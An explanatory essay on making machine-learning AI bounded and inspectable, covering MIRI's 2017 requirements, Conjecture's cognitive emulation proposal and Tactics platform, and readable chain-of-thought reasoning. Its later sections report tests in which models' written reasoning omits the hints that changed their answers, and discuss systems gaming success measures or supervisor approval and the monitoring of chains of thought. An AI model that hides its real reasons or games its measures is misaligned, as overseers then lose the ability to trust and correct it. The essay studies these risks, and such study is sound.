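# Bounded and inspectable AI systems built with machine learning

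## What MIRI asked of a safe AI design, and why learned systems do not supply it

Some AI safety researchers want to build AI systems that are bounded and inspectable while still using machine learning, the technique behind almost all current AI. A system is bounded if its developers can state reliable limits on its capabilities or effects in advance. It is inspectable if people can check how it reaches its outputs, or the evidence that those outputs are safe. Machine learning makes both harder to achieve because the part of the system that computes its outputs is learned from data. Programmers didn't write that part, so they can't explain it line by line.

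In December 2017 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, set out a strict version of the goal. It described what developers would need to know about a very capable AI system for building it to end well. Few researchers have asked for as much, so MIRI's list is a useful standard for the more modest designs that came later.

### The conditions of 2017

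MIRI was concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do intellectual work in most fields at least as well as people. An AGI is "aligned" if it does what its developers intend, including in situations they did not foresee. In the "Strategic background" section of a fundraising post, MIRI (2017) reasoned backwards from a good long-run future, asking at each step what the most likely way to get there was.

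MIRI argued that humanity does not yet know what future it wants and needs a stable period in which to find out. That period can begin only when the acute risk is over, meaning that nobody is about to cause a catastrophe with AGI. Ending that risk requires some powerful new technology. MIRI thought the most likely way to get such a technology soon enough was to use AGI itself on a fairly small set of concrete science and engineering tasks. Step 6 of the list calls for a minimal aligned AGI, with only the capabilities needed to end the period of acute risk, because MIRI expected alignment to be very hard and every further capability to make it harder.

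In *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote that developers should make alignment their top priority, over-engineer the system for safety, and also keep its capabilities to a minimum. He was correcting readers who took "minimal aligned" to mean "minimally aligned" and concluded that MIRI wanted developers to do a little safety work and then deploy. Limiting capabilities does not replace safety work, he argued, because a good plan should still hold up, or fail safely, if the system turns out much smarter than intended. He added that the list described what MIRI would be least surprised to see in a world where things had gone well, and was never MIRI's own plan of work.

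An exchange in the comments on that post shows what kind of limit MIRI's sympathisers had in mind. A reader imagined developers who have one unsolved safety problem, expect it to appear only at large scale, and therefore keep the system small. The reply was that a developer who relies heavily on such a measure is already in a bad position, and that a promising design would not search for solutions to problems its developers do not want solved. A system that searches for them and fails only for lack of hardware is much worse, because more hardware may become available.

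Step 7a concerns the organisation, which would need good security, trustworthy leadership and enough of a lead over its rivals to spend time on safety. Step 7b concerns what MIRI called "white-boxed" understanding of the machine. Developers would start building an AGI already knowing how it breaks problems into parts, which part of the system works on which problem, and how the parts interact.

Under MIRI's 7b, developers must be able to account for all of the "AGI-grade" computation in the system, meaning the computation powerful enough to matter. MIRI's model is secure software, where a security professional can explain in simple terms why the program has no unforeseen vulnerabilities. Explaining nine tenths of the computation would not be enough, since the remaining tenth might be working on a problem nobody had assigned. Developers must also state and check every basic assumption behind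 their account. They may change the system only in ways that leave them able to give the full account afterwards, which rules out a modification that improves performance but leaves part of the system unexplained. Because of this last requirement, 7b applies throughout development, and an audit at the end would not satisfy it.

In step 8, leading researchers steer early toward AGI designs that are relatively easy to understand and align. MIRI thought this was necessary because it did not expect developers to be able to align most kinds of AGI after the fact, at least not without delays of several years. MIRI aimed its own research at this step.

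MIRI offered little evidence for these arguments at the time, and conceded in the post that much of the thinking behind it had not yet been written down. In an earlier post, *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), MIRI had promised to explain why a deep understanding of how AI systems achieve their objectives was likely to be critical, and to write about ways of limiting the scope of their problem-solving. The December list mostly asserts the first point without proving it, and MIRI acknowledged that there were other, less likely paths to a good outcome. Even if full understanding would be enough for safety, it may not be necessary, and most of the later designs depend on that possibility.

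### How training produces behaviour without a design document

Current AI systems fall short of 7b because of how developers make them. The standard teaching example is a small neural network that reads handwritten digits. *Gradient descent, how neural networks learn*, a lesson from the mathematics education site 3Blue1Brown, explains this network in enough detail to show what people don't understand about it.

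The input is an image of 28 by 28 pixels, which gives 784 brightness values between 0 and 1. These feed a layer of 16 units called neurons, which feed another layer of 16, which feed ten output neurons, one for each digit. The brightest output is the network's answer. Each neuron after the input does one small sum:

a = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x values come from the previous layer. The w values, called weights, set how much each x value counts, b is an added constant called the bias, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function applied to the result. The network has 784 × 16 + 16 × 16 + 16 × 10 = 12,960 weights and 42 biases, for a total of 13,002 adjustable numbers that determine everything it does.

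The 13,002 weights and biases all start out random, so the network's answers are rubbish. To improve them, the programmer defines a cost, which measures how wrong the network is. For an image of a 3, the right output is 1 for the "3" neuron and 0 for the other nine. The cost of that image is the sum of the squared differences between the network's outputs and the right ones. If the network gives 0.4 for "3", 0.8 for "8" and 0 for the rest, the cost is (0.4 − 1)² + 0.8² = 1. Averaging the cost over tens of thousands of labelled images gives a single number, C, which can change only if the weights and biases do.

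Training is the search for values that make the cost C small. The gradient, written ∇C, is a list of 13,002 entries that shows how steeply the cost rises as each number increases. The training program takes a small step in the opposite direction by changing the numbers by −η∇C, where the constant η sets the size of the step, then computes the gradient again and repeats. 3Blue1Brown compares this method, called gradient descent, to a ball rolling downhill. The ball may settle in any of many valleys, depending on where it started, and is not guaranteed to find the lowest.

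People wrote the arrangement of the layers, the cost function and the loop that adjusts the numbers, but nobody wrote a rule for what makes a 3 a 3. The hope was that one layer would pick out short edges, the next would combine them into loops and lines, and the last would assemble these into digits. When 3Blue1Brown looked at the trained weights leading into the first of these layers, they showed no such edges and looked almost random, with some loose patterns. Anyone can print out all 13,002 numbers, but the printout does not show which part of the problem a given neuron solves, or whether it solves any one part at all, and 7b requires developers to answer that question.

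The digit reader is also a simple end-to-end system, in which one trained network does the whole task, from pixels to answer, with no designed stages in between. A programmer could instead have divided the work, with one component to find strokes, another to find loops, and a written rule to combine their outputs. Some of those components might still be learned, but each would have a stated job, and people could test whether it did that job. The end-to-end network has no such components to test separately.

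Modern systems are enormously larger than the digit reader. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, and Nate Soares, its executive director when it published the 2017 list, discuss them in *Why does gradient descent matter?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book on the danger of superhuman AI. They point out that AI engineers write ordinary readable code, but that this code adjusts the numbers, perhaps trillions of them, that make up the AI itself. An engineer can therefore know a great deal about how to grow a capable system and very little about how the resulting system works.

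Yudkowsky and Soares are arguing for an alarming conclusion, so a reader may want another source. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), is a survey by a large international group of researchers. In a passage quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, it says that predicting how and why general-purpose models acquire new capabilities is often difficult, "even for developers". It adds that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the real world. Being unable to predict what a model will do is not quite the same as not understanding its internals, but the account that 7b calls for would let developers foresee much of what they now cannot, and testing from the outside evidently does not make up for the lack of one.

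### The attempt to replace gradient descent

MIRI responded by looking for a different way to build AI. It began this work in 2017, and Soares (2018) outlined it in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*. He thought that an AGI built on principles similar to those of existing systems would be too opaque to align in practice, even after major progress on making such systems robust. MIRI therefore wanted new low-level foundations for optimisation, the kind of search that gradient descent performs. It wanted these foundations to be transparent from the start and as broadly applicable as gradient descent, though not necessarily as fast or easy to use.

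Soares compared one kind of result he thought possible to interval arithmetic. Ordinary computer arithmetic returns a single approximate number, and the user has to assume that the error is small. Interval arithmetic works with lower and upper limits instead. Given the limits on a quantity, for example, a square-root operation returns the limits on its root. This doesn't make calculations faster, and the only reason to use it is that the user knows how large the error could be.

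The programme was a long way from producing a working AI. MIRI's researchers wrote much of their code in Haskell, a language popular with mathematically minded programmers, and used high-level theory to reason about what they built. Soares warned that their algorithms would not be sorting pictures of cats any time soon, and that the case for progress rested mostly on abstract argument. MIRI had also decided to keep most results private by default, partly because it feared they might speed up the development of dangerous AI. Even so, none of the researchers expected the work to end soon.

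In *2020 Updates and Strategy*, published in December 2020, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. He did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. Part of the problem was that the work was going too slowly, given how soon they thought AGI might arrive. Some of the staff left, and others tried to rescue the research. Many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the ideas behind it.

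MIRI never released the technical details, so outsiders cannot tell which of Soares's three explanations is right, and the outcome does not prove that transparent foundations for AI are impossible. Still, the group most committed to replacing gradient descent gave up that goal as a main effort without having a replacement to offer. Anyone who still wanted a system that people could understand or limit would probably have to build it with learned components.

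### Bounded without being inspectable

A system can be bounded even if it is opaque. Soares had given the example in 2018 of AlphaGo, the Go program from the AI company DeepMind. AlphaGo reasons only about a Go board, which is one reason nobody needs to worry that it will take over the world, even on an implausibly large computer. Yet it chooses its moves with trained neural networks, which are no easier to interpret than the digit reader. The digit reader is also bounded in a small way, because it returns ten numbers even when shown a photograph of a cat. Anyone can establish this from the wiring without understanding a single weight.

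A system can also be inspectable without being bounded. For example, a short program that copies itself to every computer it can reach may be easy to read, but its author may not know how far it will spread.

Bounds like AlphaGo's are easy to impose, but they have limited use. Limiting a system's outputs does not by itself limit its effects. Ten numbers on a screen are harmless, but the same numbers in a bank's cheque-processing system can send money to the wrong place. The Go board bounds AlphaGo only because it is much simpler than the world, and an AI that carries out the science and engineering in MIRI's list has to model real laboratories and real people. Soares admitted that he could not say precisely what it means for a system to reason about the real world, which makes it hard to define a limit that such a system will stay within. General systems need a bound that does not depend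 on the task being narrow.

Later designers have kept machine learning and tried to restore human understanding in different parts of the design. Conjecture, an AI company, proposed cognitive emulation, which would build AI from understood parts that reason in human-like steps. Other researchers hope to read the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer. Guaranteed safe AI leaves the learned component opaque and adds a mathematical model of the world, a formal statement of which effects are acceptable, and a proof or probability bound that people can check. The British Safeguarded AI programme set out to build such systems, and Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI would use a predictor without goals of its own as a guardrail on other systems. Some researchers change the training itself so that the network learns numbers in a form people can read.

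## Conjecture's cognitive emulation proposal

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour announced Conjecture, a London company, in April 2022 as an alignment research startup. In February 2023, the company proposed an alternative to the large end-to-end systems that most AI developers were racing to build. *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) calls this alternative a CoEm, an AI system that is made of parts people understand, reasons in human-like steps, and has roughly human abilities.

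A CoEm would not be fully aligned. Conjecture did not expect that anyone could leave one unsupervised to look after humanity's interests. It wanted a system whose limits developers could predict and that careful people could use to speed up research, including alignment research, before anyone deployed an AGI. MIRI had a similar use in mind for its minimal aligned AGI, and Conjecture listed MIRI among the groups with similar ideas.

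### The five commitments

The first commitment is to emulate the logic of human thought rather than simulate neurons. Each step of a CoEm's reasoning could run on a neural network or on ordinary code, as long as its results matched what a person would logically do at that point. Conjecture wanted systems that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess", which excludes a program that wins by unknown means.

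Conjecture wanted people to be able to trust a cognitive emulation because they could examine its design and see what it would do. The word "emulation" may suggest a brain upload, a computer copy of a particular person's brain, which the economist Robin Hanson calls an "em", but trust in an em has a different basis. Some researchers consider ems a fairly safe route to AGI because they expect a copy made from a faithful scan to act as the person would have acted, even if nobody understands the copy, which would be as opaque as the original brain.

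The second commitment is to minimise Magic, Conjecture's term for computation that works although nobody knows how. Most modern machine learning is Magic in this sense, and so is much of human intuition. Developers usually give an AI system new abilities by training a bigger network on more data, which adds more Magic. Leahy and Alfour (2024), in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, note that this is odd in engineering. Someone who builds a faster aeroplane than anyone else presumably understands aeroplanes better, but an AI company can build a more capable model without learning why it works. Conjecture accepted that a useful CoEm would still need some Magic, but wanted developers to use as little as they could and keep track of where and why they used it.

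Conjecture compared this record-keeping to "unsafe" blocks in the programming language Rust. Rust's compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, rejects code that might read or overwrite the wrong part of memory. A programmer who needs an operation that the compiler cannot check has to put it in a block marked "unsafe". Anyone later looking for the cause of a memory fault knows to start with those blocks. Conjecture wanted developers to mark Magic in the same way, so that nothing strange happens in the background without a label. It called an unlabelled surprise a "leak".

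The comparison is a little too favorable to CoEms. An unsafe block is usually short enough for a colleague to read and check, whereas one call to a language model may use billions of weights that nobody can interpret. Even in Rust, a mistake inside one unsafe block can corrupt memory that the rest of the program depends on, so the label helps people know where to look but doesn't limit the damage.

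Conjecture's third commitment is to predict, track and bound what the system can do. Developers cannot infer which abilities a network will gain from forecasts of how its average error will fall with more data. People were still finding new abilities in GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, long after its release. Conjecture hoped that developers who understood their system would know its abilities beforehand rather than discover by accident that it had become dangerous.

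Conjecture's fourth commitment was to keep systems' abilities within the human range. Laws, contracts and audits are designed for roughly human abilities, and Conjecture thought they would keep working for machines that stayed within the same limits. It argued that humanity has long experience of building safe and beneficial systems at this level of ability, or at least of keeping the harm within acceptable limits, though it did not claim that people are inherently safe.

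Conjecture derived a test from this for whether developers are really building CoEms. When CoEms replace the people in any arrangement, the arrangement should still behave much as it did before. If it breaks or changes drastically, the developers have probably built what Conjecture called "slightly fancier unaligned AGI".

The last commitment is that a CoEm should be retargetable, so that its users can point it at many different tasks, and "corrigible-ish", so that it more or less lets people correct it. Conjecture observed that people already have these qualities to some degree. Workers take on all sorts of jobs for pay, and speedrunners, who compete to finish video games as fast as possible, put enormous effort into lowering a fairly arbitrary number. Conjecture expected that developers could reproduce this flexibility without most of the emotions, values and desires that accompany it in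 people. It gave no evidence that the flexibility can be separated from them so easily. In both of its examples, the person is willing to pursue the task because of a desire, the worker's for money and the speedrunner's for the record.

### A literature review in small steps

The February proposal contained no worked design. Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation*, published in July 2023, recommends building AI "by component" and using large language models (LLMs) sparingly. For example, suppose a health agency wants to know from medical research how far a certain drug lowers blood pressure. It could give an LLM all the papers and ask for a review, or it could divide the work as follows.

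| Step | What does the work | Is there Magic? |
|---|---|---|
| Search a database for trials of the drug and return at most 200 abstracts | Ordinary code | No |
| Sort the abstracts by whether they describe a trial in adults | One model call per abstract; code accepts only "yes" or "no" | Yes |
| Extract the drug's effect, its standard error and the sentence that contains them | One model call per paper | Yes |
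| Check that the sentence occurs in the paper and contains both numbers | Ordinary code | No |
| Average the effects | Ordinary code | No |
| Draft a summary | One model call, which a person checks against the extracted numbers | Yes |

The averaging step is simple enough for anyone to check by hand. A common method gives more weight to the more precise trials. If trial i found an effect yᵢ with standard error sᵢ, a measure of its uncertainty, then

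pooled effect = Σ(yᵢ / sᵢ²) / Σ(1 / sᵢ²)

Say there are two trials. One found that the drug lowered blood pressure by 4 units more than a placebo did, with a standard error of 1, and the other found 1 unit with a standard error of 2. The weights are 1 and 0.25, and the pooled effect is (4 + 0.25) / 1.25 = 3.4 units.

Suppose the extraction step goes wrong. The first paper also reports that patients on the drug ended 14 units below where they started, mostly because blood pressure tends to fall in any trial, and the model returns that number instead of the difference from placebo. If the standard error is again 1, the pooled effect becomes (14 + 0.25) / 1.25 = 11.4 units, which is more than three times too large. The arithmetic is correct, and the check still passes because the sentence is in the paper and contains the numbers.

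Dividing the task does help here. A pharmacologist who finds 11.4 implausible can find the mistake in the extracted sentences within a few minutes. A single request for a finished review might have produced the same wrong figure with no record of where it came from. The code also imposes limits that hold whatever happens inside the model. The sorting step can pass on only "yes" or "no", the review makes at most 401 model calls, and no part of it can send an email or order more of the drug.

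The design restricts Magic to the three model steps but does not reduce the Magic within them. The model is given the instructions a careful human reviewer would follow, but nobody knows whether it follows them in anything like a human way. Asking it to write out its reasoning would add more text to inspect, but that text may not reflect the computation behind the answer. The model may also be a large general system with many abilities that the review never uses.

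### Whether understood parts make a bounded whole

Conjecture's case for safety depends on the inference that a system will stay at human level if people understand its parts and those parts work at human level. Conjecture wrote that CoEms are understandable enough for this "by the definition of the paradigm". The definition can exclude systems that people do not understand, but it cannot show that anyone is able to build a useful system that meets it.

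Bounded, understandable components do not guarantee a bounded, understandable system. A NAND gate is an electronic component with two inputs that outputs 0 if both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. It is easy to understand and can do far less than a person. Yet engineers can build a computer out of NAND gates that can run any program that fits in its memory, including a neural network that nobody understands. What the gates do together depends on how engineers connect them, so a bound on the whole system has to cover the connections too.

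The literature review is bounded in this way because its steps run in a fixed order and no step can add another. Other systems write their own steps. Leahy and Alfour discuss one called Voyager, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to play the video game Minecraft. The language model writes short programs, called skills, that act in the game on its behalf, and later skills can reuse earlier ones. As the library of skills grows, the system can do harder things, although the language model stays the same.

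Leahy and Alfour like that Voyager stores what it learns as program code that people can read. They write that a similar system with control of an ordinary computer's keyboard and mouse would by default be quite unsafe, with "no bound on what such a system might learn or do". They propose measuring how complicated and legible the new programs are, and having people review or even write them.

That is an advantage over a file of weights, but it depends on the library staying well organized, and Voyager's did not. The library's early skills were sensible, such as making a chest or mining coal, but it later included "mineFiveCoalOresV2" and a separate skill for catching exactly five fish safely. Leahy and Alfour regard this kind of decay as the main problem to solve before such systems can grow. A reviewer might understand each of ten thousand overlapping skills and still fail to predict what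 some combination of them will do.

Speed and copying raise the same difficulty even if every CoEm is only as clever as a person. In the comments on *Cognitive Emulation* at LessWrong, a forum about AI and rationality, one reader remarked that running a single human-level system at human speed achieves no more than hiring someone, while running a thousand of them at a thousand times human speed would be a completely different AI system and would need its own solution to alignment. Those thousand copies would do a million years of human thinking every year. Each would still be within the human range as Conjecture describes it, but no existing institution has had to supervise anything similar.

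Copying can also defeat a safeguard, and the swap test would miss this if developers replaced only one person at a time. Imagine a bank where two clerks must approve every large payment. Each clerk misses one fraud in 100, and their mistakes are independent, so one fraud in 10,000 gets past both. The bank replaces one clerk with a CoEm that is just as careful and whose mistakes are also independent of the other clerk's, so the rate stays the same. Then it replaces the other clerk with a copy of the same CoEm. If the copies make the same mistakes, one fraud in 100 now gets through, a hundred times as many as before, even though each copy is as careful as the clerk it replaced.

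"Human level" can also change. Another LessWrong reader pointed out that people were bad at arithmetic until they invented positional numerals, in which the 3 in 300 means three hundreds, and then became surprisingly good at it. Nobody knows what the same brains could do with better methods. A CoEm that works out such a method might surprise its developers even if it thinks in an entirely human way.

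In its July introduction, Conjecture addressed some of this by adding restrictions. It ruled out autonomous agents and swarms, ever-larger models, big black boxes, and the use of gradient descent to train a system's whole way of acting. A person would stay involved, and the AI would consist of a library of human-level routines for particular tasks. These rules would exclude the thousand fast copies. They also change the argument, because the bound now comes from limits on number, speed and autonomy, and developers could impose those limits on a system that did not think like a person.

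The limits could also make a CoEm less useful. A person who checks one step a minute gets through 480 in an eight-hour day, which is enough for every model call in the literature review. That person could not keep up with a system doing years of research in a week, the pace that would make a CoEm valuable for ending the period of acute risk. The bound may also be easy to remove. In a 2023 interview with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, Leahy said he expected it to be straightforward to make a CoEm superhumanly intelligent just by changing variables, in which case the safety argument would fail and the people who had done it would die.

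### Objections from readers

Many commenters on *Cognitive Emulation* could not tell what Conjecture planned to do. One asked for a single concrete line of research and expected alignment problems to appear once there was one. Another wrote that the proposal "sounds like a wish to me, not like a research agenda". Conjecture had said in the post that it would share few technical details because most other developers were racing to build the most powerful and general AI they could. This puzzled a reader who thought that publishing a method for controlling AI should make everyone safer. The secrecy makes more sense if the method would also help people build human-level AI, but it meant that outsiders had no system on which to test Conjecture's safety claim.

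One reader compared the idea with earlier proposals for AI made of many components and argued that such systems are not automatically easier to interpret or correct, so this has to be shown for a particular architecture. The reader also doubted that people are a good model to copy, because they are hard to interpret, hard to persuade and often unethical. Others replied that a CoEm would at least be easier to study than a brain, since its developers could read and edit every connection, reset its memory and run it through the same situation thousands of times. That would certainly help with experiments, but developers can already do all of this with ordinary neural networks and still don't understand them.

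Conjecture's own example of chess drew a harder objection from a reader who described himself as an adequate player. He said that he looks a few moves ahead, but that most of his ability to see a good move comes from "entirely opaque intuition", which he had built up by solving puzzles and playing many games and could not pass on in words. AlphaZero, a DeepMind chess program that combines a trained network with a search through possible moves, seemed to him to play the same way. If he is right, a system that is good at chess for the same reasons humans are would contain a lot of Magic. Conjecture had admitted that human intuition counts as Magic, but did not explain what developers should do when making a system more human-like also makes it harder to understand.

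Others doubted that human institutions are as safe as Conjecture supposed when it wrote that people know a lot about building "broadly beneficial and safe" systems in the human range. One reader objected that nobody seems to know how to build even a company whose leaders don't act like film villains, racing for AI to make a competitor "dance", and that AI safety organisations were racing to increase AI's capabilities too. Someone replied that food and medicine are much safer than they were in Victorian times, so societies can learn to manage such things, though slowly. Conjecture could also defend its weaker claim, that people at least know how to keep the harm within acceptable limits. But even that depends on institutions having time to respond, and they might not have any if there were a large population of CoEms.

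Conjecture might also become another competitor. It had investors, and a CoEm that could replace an office worker would be worth a lot of money. A working CoEm might also show rivals that the approach succeeds, and they could copy it without the limits. Conjecture conceded that malicious or careless users could still cause disaster, but said it was trying to make disaster avoidable, which it thought current methods did not do. In the same interview with the Future of Life Institute, Leahy said he would keep the system secure with help from governments and use it to create enormous wealth, which he would offer to others in return for not building AGI. This plan would require Conjecture or its allies to build such a system first, and other AI companies have used much the same reasoning to justify racing.

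Several readers doubted that Conjecture could finish before ordinary machine learning produced dangerous AI. One roughly estimated that the project would take 10 to 15 years, while ordinary machine learning might become catastrophically dangerous in about five. The same reader guessed that finishing a CoEm in two or three years would take hundreds or thousands of people and at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and that Conjecture had perhaps a few million. Conjecture agreed that its path to AGI would be slower, and compared two chess systems to show why. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer of the 1990s, needed a great deal of specialised human work, while AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, is simpler in some ways and far stronger.

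### Tactics and the 2024 roadmap

The fullest account of what Conjecture built is the roadmap that Leahy and Alfour published in December 2024. By then they called the company's work "cognitive software", meaning programs for tasks that someone could write on a sheet of paper and give to an intern. They wanted programmers to treat AI like other software, with parts that people can test one at a time. Cognitive emulation was the last of the roadmap's five phases.

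The first phase was Tactics, an online platform for writing and running programs that call language models. A program on the platform is a "tactic", and it can be as short as one line:

selected_animal = $do("give me a random fluffy mammal")

The platform sends the request to a language model and stores the reply under the name selected_animal so later lines can use it. It also handles the database, user logins and the other infrastructure of a web service. A programmer can switch between models from different companies.

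The "$do" marks each use of Magic, much like "unsafe" in Rust, so someone reading a longer tactic can find every such call. Tactics therefore puts into practice the commitment to keep track of Magic. It doesn't ensure that Magic is minimised, because a programmer could just as easily write one line asking for an entire literature review. Switching models causes a further problem, because the program stays the same while a more capable network may now be answering its requests, and tests of the old network provide little evidence of what the new one will do.

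The second phase was CTAC, short for Cognitive Tactics, a programming language Conjecture designed for this kind of work. Conjecture took the idea from Ltac, a language for directing Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Ltac has a command, "try", that attempts a step and restores the previous state if the step fails. Leahy and Alfour wanted similar commands for AI. One possible command, "reflect", would have the model examine a record of what the program has just done and comment on it, and another, "reify", would turn such a record into a reusable tactic. They also suggested that the language could track uncertainty as a program runs. In December 2024 they called CTAC "an early proof of concept".

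In the third phase, programmers would combine many small tactics into large systems without the disorder seen in Voyager's skills. People could check the code before it runs, pause it while it runs, or study the record afterwards. Conjecture said it had built some tools for this, including programs that analyse a network's internal activity to help find faults in a prompt, but that they were not ready for release.

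The fourth phase, "vertical scaling", comes closest to reducing the Magic inside the model. When a task requires a model to learn something new, programmers usually train it on more data and hope it learns what they want. Leahy and Alfour proposed teaching a model one piece of knowledge at a time, checking what it had concluded from each, and undoing any step that had unwanted effects. For instance, a model trained on code might also learn about human psychology from programmers' comments. Ideally, developers would start with an "empty language model", which has learned patterns of language and reasoning but no facts, so they would know where all of its knowledge came from.

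Conjecture could not afford to train an empty language model. It was working instead on fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, which leaves in place everything the model has already learned. Leahy and Alfour called the research highly speculative. They also wrote that they had made significant progress and thought they knew "how to get all the way", but they gave no measurements, so readers cannot judge either statement.

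Cognitive emulation itself gets only a short discussion at the end. The aim is to write programs that solve problems as people do, and one milestone would be to capture the informal tricks mathematicians teach each other for finding proofs. Leahy and Alfour said they had already done a fair amount of work on this phase, but their explanation of what human cognition is and how to reproduce it would "have to wait for another day". Nearly two years after the first proposal, the readers who had asked for technical detail had a programming platform to try, but still no explanation of how a CoEm would emulate human thinking.

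The examples Conjecture published for Tactics that month were modest. One tutorial showed how to copy the web game Infinite Craft, and instructions for a simple text game followed a week later. Such examples can show that the platform is convenient to use, but they don't test whether a system built on it would stay within a stated limit while doing difficult work.

### The company in 2026

By August 2025 Conjecture was looking for new business partners for its platform and offering to build custom systems for selected firms. Its product page, *Tactics*, describes the platform as "the foundation of Cognitive Emulation". The company promised AI that customers could review at every step. It presented Tactics as a revolutionary advance on ordinary language models but gave no reliability figures or comparison with a rival product.

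In June 2026 Conjecture's website still presented cognitive emulation as the company's purpose. The home page, *Redefining AI Safety*, describes an architecture the company is building, in which AI systems follow the same reasoning as human experts. It lists no experiments, finished CoEm or customers, and the only job notice is an open invitation to "unusual talent" in London. According to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*, Leahy was chief executive until 2026 and is now US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns to prevent human extinction from superintelligent AI.

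## Readable reasoning steps as a means of inspection

If a language model works through a task in written steps, people can check the steps as well as the result. Suppose an insurer uses a model to settle travel claims. The model quotes the policy clause that applies, lists the relevant dates, works out the payment and then writes a decision. A short program can check that the clause is in the policy and that the arithmetic is right, and a clerk can judge whether the clause fits the case. If the model reaches the right payment from the wrong clause, someone who looks only at the payment will miss the mistake, and the same mistake may lead to a costly wrong payment on the next claim.

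A programmer can set up these steps as separate model calls, as in Conjecture's Tactics. A single model can also write a chain of thought before it answers, in an order it learned in training. In both cases people can read the text but not the computation that produced it, so the method is useful only to the extent that the text accurately reflects that computation.

### Two early projects

In November 2021, MIRI (2021) announced the Visible Thoughts Project to test whether training language models to produce visible thoughts would make the models easier to understand. The project focused on text adventures, in which a player types what a character does and a "dungeon master" describes what happens next. MIRI chose this format because language models were already good at English prose and a reflective author can write down why a story goes the way it does.

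MIRI wanted authors to write out the dungeon master's thoughts before each piece of story. In its sample, a zombie attacks a school of magic and a student shouts. In the thoughts, another student, Lior, recognises the voice but doesn't know about the zombie, and so worries that the shouter is about to start a fire. Lior then tells the player about this worry. The thoughts were supposed to help produce the story, so an explanation added afterwards would not have counted.

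MIRI wanted each full "run" to have about 1,000 steps and 300,000 words, most of them thoughts, and estimated that one run would take a skilled author two months. It offered $20,000 for each of the first ten runs it accepted and $1 million for the next hundred. It planned to then retrain a model such as GPT-3 to predict the next thoughts from the story so far, and the next piece of story from those thoughts. If this worked, a stranger could read the thoughts to predict where the story was going, and an operator could edit a thought to change the story in a controlled way.

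Nate Soares, who wrote the announcement, had little hope for alignment plans that depend on an AI having human-readable thoughts, but he wanted evidence about whether current systems could work that way. He acknowledged that the experiment would not constrain how the network produced its thoughts internally.

The first partial run that met MIRI's standard arrived in January 2022 and had 266 steps at the time. In March 2023 MIRI replaced the $20,000 prizes with a rate of $10 a step for new runs. It stopped recruiting writers that October and closed the project in May 2024. MIRI had hoped to get the dataset and to find someone who could build an organisation to produce it, but "neither hope played out", according to its *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024). Machine learning had also advanced, so data that would have been useful in 2022 might no longer be useful. The newsletter mentions no trained model,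 and the hypothesis seems to have gone untested in the form MIRI proposed.

The applied machine learning lab Ought (2022) made a more general case for readable steps. It placed AI systems on a spectrum from process-based systems, in which people understand how the task is divided and supervise the reasoning, to outcome-based systems, which developers train end to end and judge by final results.

One of Ought's examples is an adviser on business decisions. An outcome-based adviser would learn to pick actions that look good in hindsight by training on the returns from past trades, product launches and hires. A process-based adviser would imitate actions that a human supervisor approves in advance after evaluating them thoroughly with AI tools. An intermediate design might imitate human decisions but let an opaque predictor choose among options that look about equally good.

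Ought gave two reasons to prefer process. In the short term, it lets developers apply AI to tasks that have no outcomes to train on, such as long-range forecasts and policy decisions. In the long term, a system trained on a measure of success may learn to game that measure, with catastrophic results if the system is powerful enough.

Supervising a system's process limits its performance, because the system can't easily adopt a brilliant strategy that no supervisor would approve. The same restriction makes it safer. But a system could game the supervisor's approval by writing steps that look sensible and have little to do with how it chose. Ought used these principles to build Elicit, a research assistant that carried out literature reviews by combining model calls. A useful product of this kind shows that people can divide the work into steps, but not that the reasons stated in each step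 are the real ones.

### Testing whether the written reasons are the real ones

Written reasoning is faithful if the reasons in the text are the ones that produced the answer. An insurer's model might approve a claim because a note on the form reads "probably fine", then quote a suitable policy clause and leave out the note. That reasoning would be unfaithful, but a clerk reading it would find nothing wrong.

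Researchers usually don't know a model's real reasons for an answer, so they set up cases where they know one of them. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

In 2025, Anthropic ran a test of this kind on its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Anthropic found that when the hint changed a model's answer, the reasoning mentioned the hint as little as 25% of the time for Claude and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

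Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Among answers that changed, the share whose reasoning mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The reasoning mentioned hints that appealed to the user's opinion 53.9% of the time and hints that appealed to consistency 35.5% of the time.

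These figures may somewhat understate the models' faithfulness. Young's total of 41,832 runs matches asking each model each question once without a hint and once with each of the six hints. A model's answers can vary from run to run, so some may have changed by chance rather than because of the hint, and a faithful text would then have no reason to mention it. The test is also difficult because taking a hint requires almost no reasoning, so a model can do it without writing anything down. Still, chance alone is unlikely to explain such large differences between models given the same questions, and a developer can't assume that a chain of thought lists every important influence on the answer.

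### Monitoring without complete faithfulness

In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and several other organisations published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025). The paper called monitoring a model's written reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. Since current models reason in ordinary language, a person or a second model can read the text and look for an intention to misbehave.

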